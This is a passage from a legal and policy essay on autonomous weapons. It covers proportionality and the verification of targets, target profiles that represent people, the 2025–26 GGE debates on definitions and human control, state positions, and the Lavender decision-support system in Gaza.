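One way is to return the decision to a person. The munition finds a vehicle, circles and sends back pictures, and a person judges whether the likely harm is excessive. People already make such judgements quickly. When NATO forces find a target they had not planned to strike, an officer with the necessary authority approves the attack after an estimate of the civilian harm. Referring the munition's decision to a person needs a working radio link and takes time, as Sari acknowledges. If the munition waits for an answer, version C becomes version B for that strike, and the commander keeps the automated search but gives up the autonomous attack.

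The commander could instead leave the assessment to the machine. Software might estimate how many people are within the blast radius, but it would also need a value for destroying this vehicle at this point in the campaign and a limit on acceptable harm. The law provides no unit for comparing that value with the harm. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and thinks current AI cannot make the judgement it requires. A commander might set a fixed limit in advance, such as no strike if the camera detects more than one civilian, but that limit could be too strict for a missile launcher about to fire and too lax for a broken-down vehicle that no longer matters.

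The remaining option is to have the weapon break off whenever civilians may be at risk. It then strikes only when it detects no potential harm to civilians or civilian objects, so it doesn't have to weigh such harm against military advantage. This demands less of the technology, but the weapon will abandon many lawful attacks, and both Amoroso and Sari think that this severely limits its military usefulness. Sari adds that avoiding civilian objects is harder than avoiding people, since almost any inhabited area has fences, crops and power lines.

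Breaking off also works only if the weapon can detect the risk. A camera can detect a family in a field but not one asleep in a house. A Harpy that senses only radar signals would need another sensor to detect either. The safest version would therefore treat every building as occupied and stay well away from it. The ICRC similarly proposes using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, but it wants people to exclude all other places before launch. Here the weapon would have to recognise those places in flight.

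A commander can combine these methods. The munitions could strike in open country, break off near buildings and refer cases in between to a person. If the link failed, they would break off in those cases too.

### When must a person check each target?

Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part in verification, other things being equal, if they can feasibly carry out some or all of it with more confidence than the machine. Boothby applies the same reasoning to the choice of aircraft, arguing that the attacker should send a crewed mission if it can fulfil the duty to verify and an autonomous one can't.

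Similarly, the ICRC holds that an attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows human intervention. This can also apply to a choice between two autonomous weapons. If only one munition accepts a command to stop, the attacker may have to use it. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether a machine may verify a target, but they agree that the law can require human involvement when it is feasible.

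Sari rejects the further claim that a person must always be involved. Suppose a missile flies at a ship at 300 metres a second and the radar first detects it 6 kilometres away. The crew has 20 seconds to stop it, and a person who studied the screen for ten seconds would use half that time. If the ship is far from any civilian traffic, this check would protect hardly anyone. In such cases Sari would even allow a machine to carry out all four parts of the verification, provided it can reach the required certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

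Most cases are less clear. In the earlier example, an area contains 4 air-defence vehicles and 400 lorries, and the software on average matches 3.8 real targets and 4 lorries. Suppose an analyst reviews each match and rejects three-quarters of the wrong ones, but one real target in ten escapes during the delay. On average, the review prevents 3 wrong strikes but lets 0.38 real targets escape. If there are only 36 lorries, the same number of real targets escape, but the review prevents 0.27 wrong strikes.

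In the crowded area, it would be very hard to argue that having the analyst look was not feasible. In the quieter area, the commander might be able to argue this if the escaping vehicles were about to shoot down friendly aircraft, but not if the vehicles were parked and likely to stay there. The answer depends on the traffic and the urgency as well as on the technology. It also depends on how well the analyst performs, because an analyst who approves every match adds delay but no protection.

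The answer can also change while the munitions are in the air. Suppose jamming makes a human check impossible at 14:00 but stops at 14:40, and the munitions can then send pictures and receive a command to stop. If an analyst is free and the targets aren't urgent, a commander who doesn't have the analyst check the targets is no longer doing everything feasible, even if the launch was lawful.

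## Can a target profile be lawful when the targets are people?

Suppose the commander in version C keeps the same ten munitions, 100-square-kilometre area and two-hour window, but replaces the profile of an air-defence vehicle with that of an enemy soldier. An air-defence vehicle is a military objective by nature and will usually still be one when the window closes. A person's legal status is much less stable, because a civilian can become a lawful target for a few minutes and a soldier can stop being one within seconds by surrendering.

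### Who is a lawful target, and for how long?

IHL allows attacks on members of a state's armed forces and on members of other organised armed groups whose continuing role is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, whom an attacker may target only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers still disagree about what counts as direct participation, and the answer can depend on motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants them for personal gain, the theft is not direct participation and the thief remains protected. If the thief wants to help the other side, the theft is direct participation and an attacker may target the thief while it lasts. A camera records the thief's movements but not the motive, and the movements may be identical in both cases. A human observer may not know the motive either, but could learn it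 from an informant or an intercepted call. If doubt remains, Additional Protocol I presumes that the person is a civilian.

A profile that matches only people in enemy uniform would avoid some of these problems, but soldiers can also become protected. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers people who are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so the weapon would have to distinguish between being hurt and being unable to fight.

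### Laying down a weapon and shouldering one

The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands to surrender with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. To a sensor, their movements could look much the same, because both soldiers have a rifle close to the body and raise their arms. They differ in where the rifle ends up, which smoke, darkness or a low wall may hide from a camera.

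The example is good evidence against a crude profile such as "human shape with rifle". It is weaker evidence against software that analyses several seconds of clear video, because such software might well learn to distinguish the two movements. But it would also have to interpret them, and no single gesture counts as surrender everywhere. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or appear to advance when stumbling towards the enemy line to find a medic. A person can consider whether the rest of the soldier's unit has stopped firing, or whether somebody with a loudspeaker has just told the unit to walk out.

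The available time is also short. If a munition confirms its target and then dives for six seconds, the soldier may drop the rifle in the third second. A human drone pilot has just as little time but can steer away. The munition could do so only if its software kept checking for signs of surrender until impact and recognised them. The commander who activated it an hour earlier cannot have taken the surrender into account, because it had not yet happened.

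For these reasons the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL. It does not claim that existing law already forbids every such use, but it wants a treaty to ban weapons designed or used in this way.

### When mass use could mean that nobody survives

IHL also prohibits denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an attacker may break this rule by using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, especially in large numbers, such as in swarms.

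Suppose thirty soldiers hold a trench, and twenty munitions attack it one after another. The first ten strikes kill ten soldiers and leave another ten too badly wounded to fight, so half of the twenty survivors are now protected. If the next munition can't distinguish the wounded from the rest and is equally likely to hit any survivor, it has a one in two chance of hitting a protected person. That chance rises as more soldiers are wounded or surrender. The remaining munitions will keep attacking the survivors even if all of them are trying to surrender.

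One objection is that the rule traditionally concerns orders, threats and intentions, and a commander may use such weapons without intending to kill everyone. The ICRC allows for this by writing that such use "may" violate the rule, depending on the circumstances. Its argument is convincing if there are enough munitions to kill the whole unit and nobody can recall them, since the commander then knows beforehand that surrendering will save no one. It is much less convincing if two munitions attack a battalion of 600.

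### Does the law allow killing by category?

Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, compares IHL with human rights law. Brehm finds some scope for lawful use of autonomous weapons where IHL permits force against a category of people. An army may attack soldiers for being enemy soldiers, for example, even a cook asleep in a tent. She finds extremely little room for weapons that work by category under human rights law, which requires a justification for using force against each particular person. Police may not shoot a sleeping member of a criminal gang just for belonging to it.

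The distinction matters in war too, because soldiers also do police work, for example at checkpoints or during riots in occupied towns. According to Brehm, human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict unless IHL displaces it, and people using an autonomous weapon must be able to determine in time which rules govern each use of force. Outside the conduct of hostilities, a person must be actively engaged in each use of force. In the conduct of hostilities, people must keep active control over every attack, continuously or at frequent intervals, and limit each attack in space and time. Brehm thus accepts killing by category in some circumstances, but under these rules a commander could not activate the munitions and stop paying attention for two hours.

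Brehm's second paper, *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, is more sceptical and calls for a ban. Its legal objections draw on "signature strikes", American drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour resembled that of militants. Although people took part before and during each strike, critics found that the categories did not match the legal definitions of a lawful target and that the evidence about the men was too weak. A machine that works from a profile would have both problems. Detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

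Profiles can also treat some groups worse than others. If a profile includes sex and apparent age, civilian men of military age lose protection that other civilians keep, which may violate IHL's ban on adverse distinction. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) cites a United Nations expert on disability who doubted that a weapon could judge whether a disabled person's assistive device was a threat. A crutch held at hip height, for instance, might look like a rifle.

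### The argument from dignity

None of these objections would apply to a weapon that struck only enemy soldiers who were fit to fight and had not surrendered, but the argument from dignity still would. Automated Decision Research, a project linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, objects to "digital dehumanisation", in which a machine reduces people to data and harms them on that basis. Article 36 objects partly to how the decision is made. It argues that killing someone should be an intentional act by a person who understands what it means, and who may decide not to attack even when the target fits the description. A soldier might hold fire on a frightened eighteen-year-old whom the law allows them to shoot, whereas a commander who approves a profile makes the decision before anyone has seen the eighteen-year-old.

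The dignity argument identifies something that the legal objections leave out, but it is better support for a new treaty than for the claim that target profiles of people are already illegal. A gunner who fires a shell at map coordinates doesn't consider the individual soldiers it kills, and few people think that this makes artillery unlawful. Defenders of the argument can reply that a shell doesn't sort people by their characteristics, but sorting is not obviously worse, since it might spare a civilian whom the shell would have killed. The most likely legal basis for the argument is the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies, but states disagree about how much it can prohibit by itself. The ICRC leaves both the clause and the ethical questions out of its legal analysis, though it still gives ethical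 unacceptability as one of its two reasons for a ban.

### The case for allowing it

Defenders of such weapons can argue from the rule on status, which lets an army attack enemy soldiers without assessing whether each one poses a threat. Under that rule, a profile of "enemy soldier" seems no more arbitrary than a profile of "enemy tank". Some lawyers think an attacker who could safely capture a soldier should not kill them, but this is controversial. The rule on status is a good answer to the claim that IHL requires an individual justification for every killing. But it does not solve the problem of soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because the permission to attack them based on their status ends when they are out of the fight.

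A second argument is that some places contain only fighters. After weeks of surveillance, a commander may be almost certain that no civilian is left in a trench system or on the ground in front of it. That largely removes the risk of mistaking a civilian for a soldier. But a trench under attack will also contain wounded soldiers, and probably army medics, and IHL protects both even though they wear the enemy's uniform.

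Article 36 also objects to the related idea of clearing a zone of people and letting the weapon treat anyone who enters as a target. People who wander in would have to show that they are not targets, as they would with profiles of things a weapon must spare. The objection is strongest for land that civilians want to return to. It is weaker for a strip between two armies that nobody could cross by accident, although a deserter might cross it to surrender.

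The comparison with artillery comes closest to answering the objection about surrender and wounds. Gunners routinely shell trenches without assessing each person in them, and some of their shells kill people who were already wounded. Article 41 allows for this by protecting a person whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as out of the fight. A gun crew ten kilometres away can't see a soldier raising both hands, and usually breaks no rule if a shell already in the air kills that soldier.

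The comparison still doesn't cover most of what version C would do. The crew must stop firing when an observer reports a surrender, but the munitions may keep attacking for two hours. Unlike shells, which land on a place, the munitions search for individuals, including a wounded man crawling away from the trench. They also carry cameras. If anyone watching the video would have seen the raised hands, it is hard to accept that nobody "should" have recognised the surrender merely because the attacker arranged for nobody to watch.

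A use that closely resembled artillery fire would be easier to defend. The commander might send three munitions at a trench full of unhurt soldiers who don't expect an attack, with all three due to strike within ten seconds. Hardly anybody would be wounded yet, and nobody would have had time to surrender. A narrower profile might also help. If a weapon guarding a base struck only the source of rifle fire, within a second of the shot, its target would almost certainly not be surrendering, and a wounded soldier who is still shooting has no protection. The weapon could still kill a farmer shooting at crows, so it could be used only where there are no civilians. Existing law probably allows a few uses of this kind, which are much more limited than sending munitions to search 100 square kilometres for soldiers.

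### The proposed ban and its supporters

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed wording for a ban, because the GGE's draft contained none. States would prohibit, "in all circumstances", the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Much of this wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty banning them. The ban would not stop an autonomous weapon from destroying a tank with its crew inside, because the profile represents the tank. The ban would prohibit the surprise attack on the trench. It is less clear whether it would cover the weapon that responds to gunfire, because a rifle shot indicates that a person is present but may not count as representing one.

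There are precedents for banning a weapon against people but not against objects. The ICRC lists anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and bullets that explode in the human body, and notes that armies could go on developing similar weapons for use against equipment. The mines are the best precedent, because states banned them on the basis of whom they hit. The lasers and bullets are weaker precedents, because states banned them for the injuries they cause, and an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one with the same warhead.

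The ICRC defends the words "in all circumstances" by warning that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons. It also argued in its position paper that a ban would match present practice and would work best before anyone developed such weapons. If the report from Chasiv Yar is true, Ukrainian drones of this kind had already killed soldiers by the time the paper appeared.

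There appears to be no 2026 count of the states that support this particular ban. The large numbers cited in the debate measure support for a treaty in general. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026, and 163 states voted in October for negotiations on rules, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. A government can support a treaty without supporting this ban, and Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not yet addressed weapons that target people.

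The evidence about the ban itself is older and more limited. Austria and Palestine had proposed one in the GGE by 2023. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, reports that thirteen states and groups of states used submissions to the UN Secretary-General to raise the issue of weapons that target people, and that states from different regions called for a prohibition, including the Caribbean Community as a bloc. Forty states endorsed a conference summary that described the targeting of people as a pressing ethical issue, but this did not amount to endorsing a ban. Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that "many governments" wanted one but gave no number. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also spoke in favour of prohibiting such weapons in November 2026. The ICRC repeated its call for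 a prohibition after that month's conference.

Opponents are hard to count for a similar reason: the firmest reject binding rules of any kind. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and Minor had also listed India among the states that did not support legal regulation. Their opposition to a treaty implies opposition to a ban within it, but doesn't establish that they all want weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the GGE's final report no longer mentioned ethical considerations after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

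Some governments may prefer to ban only autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people. A 2019 German army paper, which Article 36 discusses, raised particular concerns about these weapons and suggested that prohibiting a narrowly defined group of them would be enough. Article 36 considers this too narrow, partly because weapons aimed at vehicles and buildings can also kill the people inside.

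## What have states said and agreed about approving targets and profiles?

Governments have to agree on which weapons count as autonomous before they can regulate them, and this has forced them to take a position on profile approval. If a person who approves a target profile has selected the target, the Harpy and the munitions in version C only carry out a human choice and are not autonomous weapons. If the person has selected only a type of target, the weapon selects the individual targets.

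The United States Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which Sari quotes, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition distinguishes choosing a target from choosing a description, but the words "specific target groups" make the distinction less clear. Four tanks that the operator has seen in a field are clearly such a group. Every tank of a certain model in a province is also a group in ordinary English, but if that counted, hardly any weapon would be autonomous.

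### Does setting the profile count as selecting the target?

According to Sari, the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that a system such as the Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. On that view, the Phalanx, the best-known weapon with a target profile, is not autonomous. The ICRC's 2015 definition suggests that it is, because the definition counts searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target as part of "selecting", and the Phalanx does all of these by itself.

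The GGE argued about the same problem in September 2025, when the draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that one of the most debated issues was whether to add "identify". Adding it could narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to identify, select and engage a target by itself. A government could then argue that munitions fell outside the definition if a commander had given them a description of an air-defence vehicle, because the commander had already identified the target.

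The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put "identify" back in December 2025 and added a clause as a safeguard. A weapon still counts as autonomous under the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the chair meant this clause to address concerns about a narrower definition, although a few participants at a consultation in January thought it inadequate. The clause contradicts the British argument of 2018, because it counts a Harpy as autonomous even though people load its signal library. The munitions in version C also count as autonomous.

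In March 2026 the draft gained a second sentence, which excludes a weapon from the definition if the people behind the attack have chosen "the specific target(s)". By June this had become "the specific target or group of targets". The draft describes these people as those "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", which is close to the wording of Article 57. This covers headquarters staff as well as the crew, but apparently not the engineers who built the profile.

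### How small must a "group" be?

The word "group" raised the same difficulty as in the American directive. On 31 August 2026, the first day of the GGE's final session, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair had avoided "group of specific targets" because that would treat each member of the group as an individual target and make the words "the group" unnecessary.

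Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" for that reason. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Bangladesh's delegate warned that a "specific group" might let a weapon pick individual targets from a broader category, and argued that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets". Panama and Colombia also preferred this wording, which the ICRC had proposed, and New Zealand thought it could be helpful.

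Bangladesh's delegate came closer than most in that debate to asking for target-specific authorization. But the sentence under discussion only determines which weapons the definition excludes. Narrowing that exception would bring more weapons under the rules without requiring anyone to choose each target.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record the interpretation that a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", according to the United Nations transcript, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if the system determines which members of a category to strike. The number of targets therefore does not matter. Forty tanks in a column that a drone has filmed can be a specific group, while two missile launchers that might be somewhere in a forest are only instances of a category.

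This interpretation leaves some cases open. Suppose that intelligence places the enemy's third air-defence battery, with six vehicles, somewhere in the 100 square kilometres of version C. The staff have determined a particular formation, but the munitions recognise only the type of vehicle. If a vehicle of that type from the fourth battery drives into the area, they will strike it too. It is hard to say that people have determined the group to be struck when the munitions cannot distinguish its vehicles from others of the same type. The better reading is that this deployment still falls under the definition, but a government could cite the chair's example of "a particular formation" to argue that it does not.

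The table applies the two wordings to four cases.

| What the people behind the attack know | "Specific group of targets", as the chair explained it | "Group of specific targets", as Bangladesh understood it |
|---|---|---|
| One warehouse, which the pilot has marked | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Six vehicles in one wood, which a drone has just filmed | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon, if people have determined each vehicle |
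| A named battery, somewhere in 100 square kilometres | Disputable | Autonomous |
| Only that any air-defence vehicle in the area is to be struck | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The second row also depends on time. Ireland called the exception a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target or group degrades the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. If the munitions reach the wood in two minutes, the six vehicles are probably still there. After ninety minutes, four may have left, and four that nobody had determined may have arrived from another unit. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand supported the idea. Germany thought it might prevent the exception from letting fire-and-forget weapons escape the definition. The chair's interpretation of 4 September does not mention time.

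South Africa proposed that the definition cover weapons that can "positively identify" a target, in order to add certainty and reliability. But putting this quality standard in the definition could have exempted unreliable weapons from the rules. If a drone regularly mistook milk tankers for missile launchers, its owner could claim that it could not positively identify its targets and that the rules on autonomous weapons therefore did not apply to it.

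The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. The American directive, by contrast, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous by what it is *intended* to engage. The difference could matter for a bomb like the SPICE-250 if its maker adds software that can find a substitute target but the air force forbids pilots to use that function. The bomb could be semi-autonomous under the directive, but it has the capability described in the GGE's definition and falls outside that definition only in attacks where people have determined the specific target.

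The same drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon one day and an ordinary weapon the next. France was comfortable with this because IHL applies to the drone either way. New Zealand wanted states to read the exception narrowly, so that nobody would treat it as an exemption from other relevant safeguards. The exception would also be hard to apply after a strike. For example, the drone at Zaporizhzhia meets the definition if it was searching for propane tanks in general, but arguably not if it was searching for that one petrol station.

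### What the drafts ask people to do

The December 2025 draft shows most fully what governments were prepared to discuss. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase vague enough for almost everyone to accept, and lists measures that states should take. One is to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the *effects* of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander can assess those effects before launch by studying how the munitions are likely to behave in a given area, and the draft does not call for a human to assess each object.

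Another measure is to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS [lethal autonomous weapon systems] can undertake autonomously". A cap on autonomous engagements makes sense only if a weapon may carry out more than one after a single human decision. On this point the draft is closer to the ICRC, which lets a commander judge several attacks when activating the weapon, than to the organisation Article 36, which wants a new decision for each attack.

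The draft doesn't require a supervisor either. Under the draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself. A munition without a radio link could meet this condition with a timer. The draft does rule out weapons that significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention, so version C would fail if the munitions could widen their search area or add a new type of vehicle to the profile.

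A further clause restricts the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC cites this clause as an earlier version of its proposed limit to military objectives by nature, but the clause is looser, because "military object" is not the term in Additional Protocol I and a government could read it as covering a civilian van that soldiers have borrowed. The clause had disappeared by July 2026.

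The remaining measures were not new. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) shows that the group had agreed three years earlier that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. Governments that resist a treaty can accept such limits fairly easily because the limits don't include figures. A commander who allows attacks on every kind of vehicle across a whole province for a month has still limited the targets, scope and duration.

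At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. The American phrase describes a person's state of mind, so a commander could satisfy it by activating the munitions honestly and carefully, even with no influence over them afterwards.

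The British delegation preferred "control and human judgement". It explained that people exercise judgement, while states put measures in place to control their systems. In this word order, "human" need not apply to "control", so the control could be a geographical boundary or a timer. The phrase probably also helped because it avoids the two words that the United States had refused to accept.

Turkey wanted to make the same point explicitly. It welcomed the chair's suggestion in August that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and asked the chair to restore a sentence to the effect that human control does not imply constant direct control. On 4 September it recorded this as its own understanding. Such a sentence would exclude the idea that a person must be able to intervene at every moment until impact. It would rule out hardly any serious position, since neither the ICRC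 nor Article 36 demands constant direct control.

### What the group adopted on 4 September

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though delegates finished early the next morning. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States had sought flexibility in it, including on how people exercise judgement.

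A week later the chair summarised the agreed elements for the diplomats preparing the Review Conference. According to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements include a definition, a statement that IHL applies, and related prohibitions and regulations. They also require control and human judgement, set out how people exercise them, and require that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". The last part concerns responsibility and accountability.

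The July draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC had urged states to keep this. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits all four terms, along with references to design and development, and covers only IHL rather than international law as a whole. This matters for profile approval because a commander who hasn't seen the targets has to rely on the weapon behaving as expected. An assurance that its effects "can be understood" is weaker, because people can understand that a weapon is erratic.

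The limits on target types, area and duration probably survived in some form. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September session, the chair described one of the measures on control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, which contained such limits. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses. Turkey recorded its understanding of a provision on mission parameters a few hours before adoption, so that provision was also still in the text then. Turkey understood it to mean that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a human being has previously authorized, which is a fair description of version C.

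### Where governments stand

Governments often explain their positions on a treaty at length but say much less about who must judge what. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists only two national working papers for the GGE's 2026 sessions, from Egypt and Turkey, so most recent positions have to come from what delegates said at the sessions.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important element in complying with IHL, but that each state should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It sees no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and thinks that autonomous weapons can bring big advantages. This position allows almost any form of control, including profile approval. A state could require an officer to approve each vehicle, or treat the design of the software as its form of control.

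The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, but it has engaged with the question in more detail. Its 2025 working paper, which Sari cites, distinguished a weapon that can take every step of an engagement by itself from one that an operator fires expecting it to lock on to an intended target. In August 2026 the United States suggested that people who set "criteria for the system to engage a target" have determined only a set of *potential* targets. It therefore treats approving a profile as different from choosing a target, but does not conclude that a person must choose the target.

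The United Kingdom regards the human being as the accountable agent: "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human." That sounds like the ICRC's position that people must make the legal assessments. But the UK does not specify in this statement when the person must exercise this judgement or whether it must concern a particular object, so a British commander could presumably exercise it over a profile, an area and a time window.

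Ukraine supported the draft and agreed that nobody can pass responsibility to machines. It added that judgement and control "are not absolute", and that the wording must take account of realistic uses of these weapons in war. This qualification is significant because Ukraine's drones routinely lose their radio links. At the preparatory meeting, China only welcomed the report and supported further rules within the convention, so we can infer little about its view of individual targets from what it said there.

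As a group, the states that want a treaty do not want a person to choose every target. Brazil spoke on 31 August for 39 parties to the convention, including France, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan. They considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The African Group also wanted negotiations. It asked that decisions to use force remain subject to "meaningful human involvement", but also that the rules leave room for lawful technologies that states need for their defence.

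The Holy See went much further, proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". Under the second prohibition, any expected civilian death would rule out the weapon, which would remove most of the need to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The proposal would still allow profile approval on the open sea. Most governments that support a treaty would regulate profile approval, and most that oppose one would leave it to the existing rules, so support for a treaty is a poor guide to whether a government accepts the practice.

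### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. A group of 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, and more than 70 had said so by the end of the March 2026 session. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party could still block negotiations.

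The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that states compromised by agreeing to work towards a possible accord by 2028.

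Nobody knows yet whether the accord would be binding. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the outstanding issues, and the new mandate still allows a lot of deliberation. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing IHL continues to apply in the meantime.

### What these texts can prove about existing law

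Governments were careful to keep the September text from being used as proof of new law. They agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It denied that accepting the wording amounted to recognising customary law. A customary rule requires consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires that practice. In Turkey's view, most of the obligations under discussion do not meet that test.

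The omissions are even weaker evidence. The text contains no express duty to assess each target, but such a duty may still exist, because governments can leave a rule out to avoid weakening it. For example, the December draft told states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" might weaken duties that already existed.

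The definition, too, leaves open whether a person must assess each target, since a weapon that meets it can be lawful and one that does not can still be used to commit a war crime. It does establish that a person who approves a profile has not determined the specific target, which is a useful admission from governments that once argued otherwise.

The structure of the text is better evidence. By consensus, states defined a class of weapons that strike objects no person has specifically determined, prohibited some of these weapons, and described how people should control the rest. If states had believed that every such strike was already illegal, they would have prohibited the whole class. A government that does believe this could reply that the text bans any weapon that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, and that this ban covers the whole class. The reply is logically sound, but it would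 mean that the control measures apply only to banned weapons, and diplomats are unlikely to have spent three years negotiating such measures.

This counts against the strictest view, that a person must always pick the target. It doesn't help much in choosing between the ICRC and Sari, because both accept that legal duties bind people, not machines, and both could agree to a text that calls for human judgement about a weapon's effects. The negotiators did not address whether the munition's own check of a vehicle is part of the legal assessment or only a technical step.

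## Does having a person approve each target protect civilians better?

Much of the appeal of target-specific authorization comes from the assumption that a person who looks at each vehicle before a strike will notice the milk tanker that a munition would have hit. Version B of the air-defence example, in which software proposes each target and a person approves it, tests that assumption.

Software that only recommends targets, which militaries call a decision-support system, is not an autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this distinction has made it look more harmless than it is. Its use also provides the best available evidence on what individual approval achieves. In version A, people find and study the target themselves, so it's hard to separate the value of the final approval from that of the earlier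 work. In version B, the machine finds the target, so most of the protection that people provide has to come from the approval. The evidence isn't perfectly comparable, since much of it concerns people and buildings, whose legal status is harder to judge than a missile launcher's.

### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli army has used two such systems in Gaza. Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender suggests people. The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target, and the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at its peak.

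About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the software's choices by hand and found that 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt the list without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. For supposed junior militants, they only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, who felt like nothing more than a stamp of approval, spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

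At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. Checking each target's sex would have removed any women among them. But the officers described a common mistake in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, and the check approved those men every time.

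The 90 per cent figure measured only affiliation with Hamas, and a person can have links to Hamas and still be a legally protected civilian. The figure also applied only to the threshold that the staff had tested. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that the software then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The army rejects this account. On its website, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It says that an analyst must identify each target, another officer must approve the identification, and a commander must decide on each strike after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. It also says that neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

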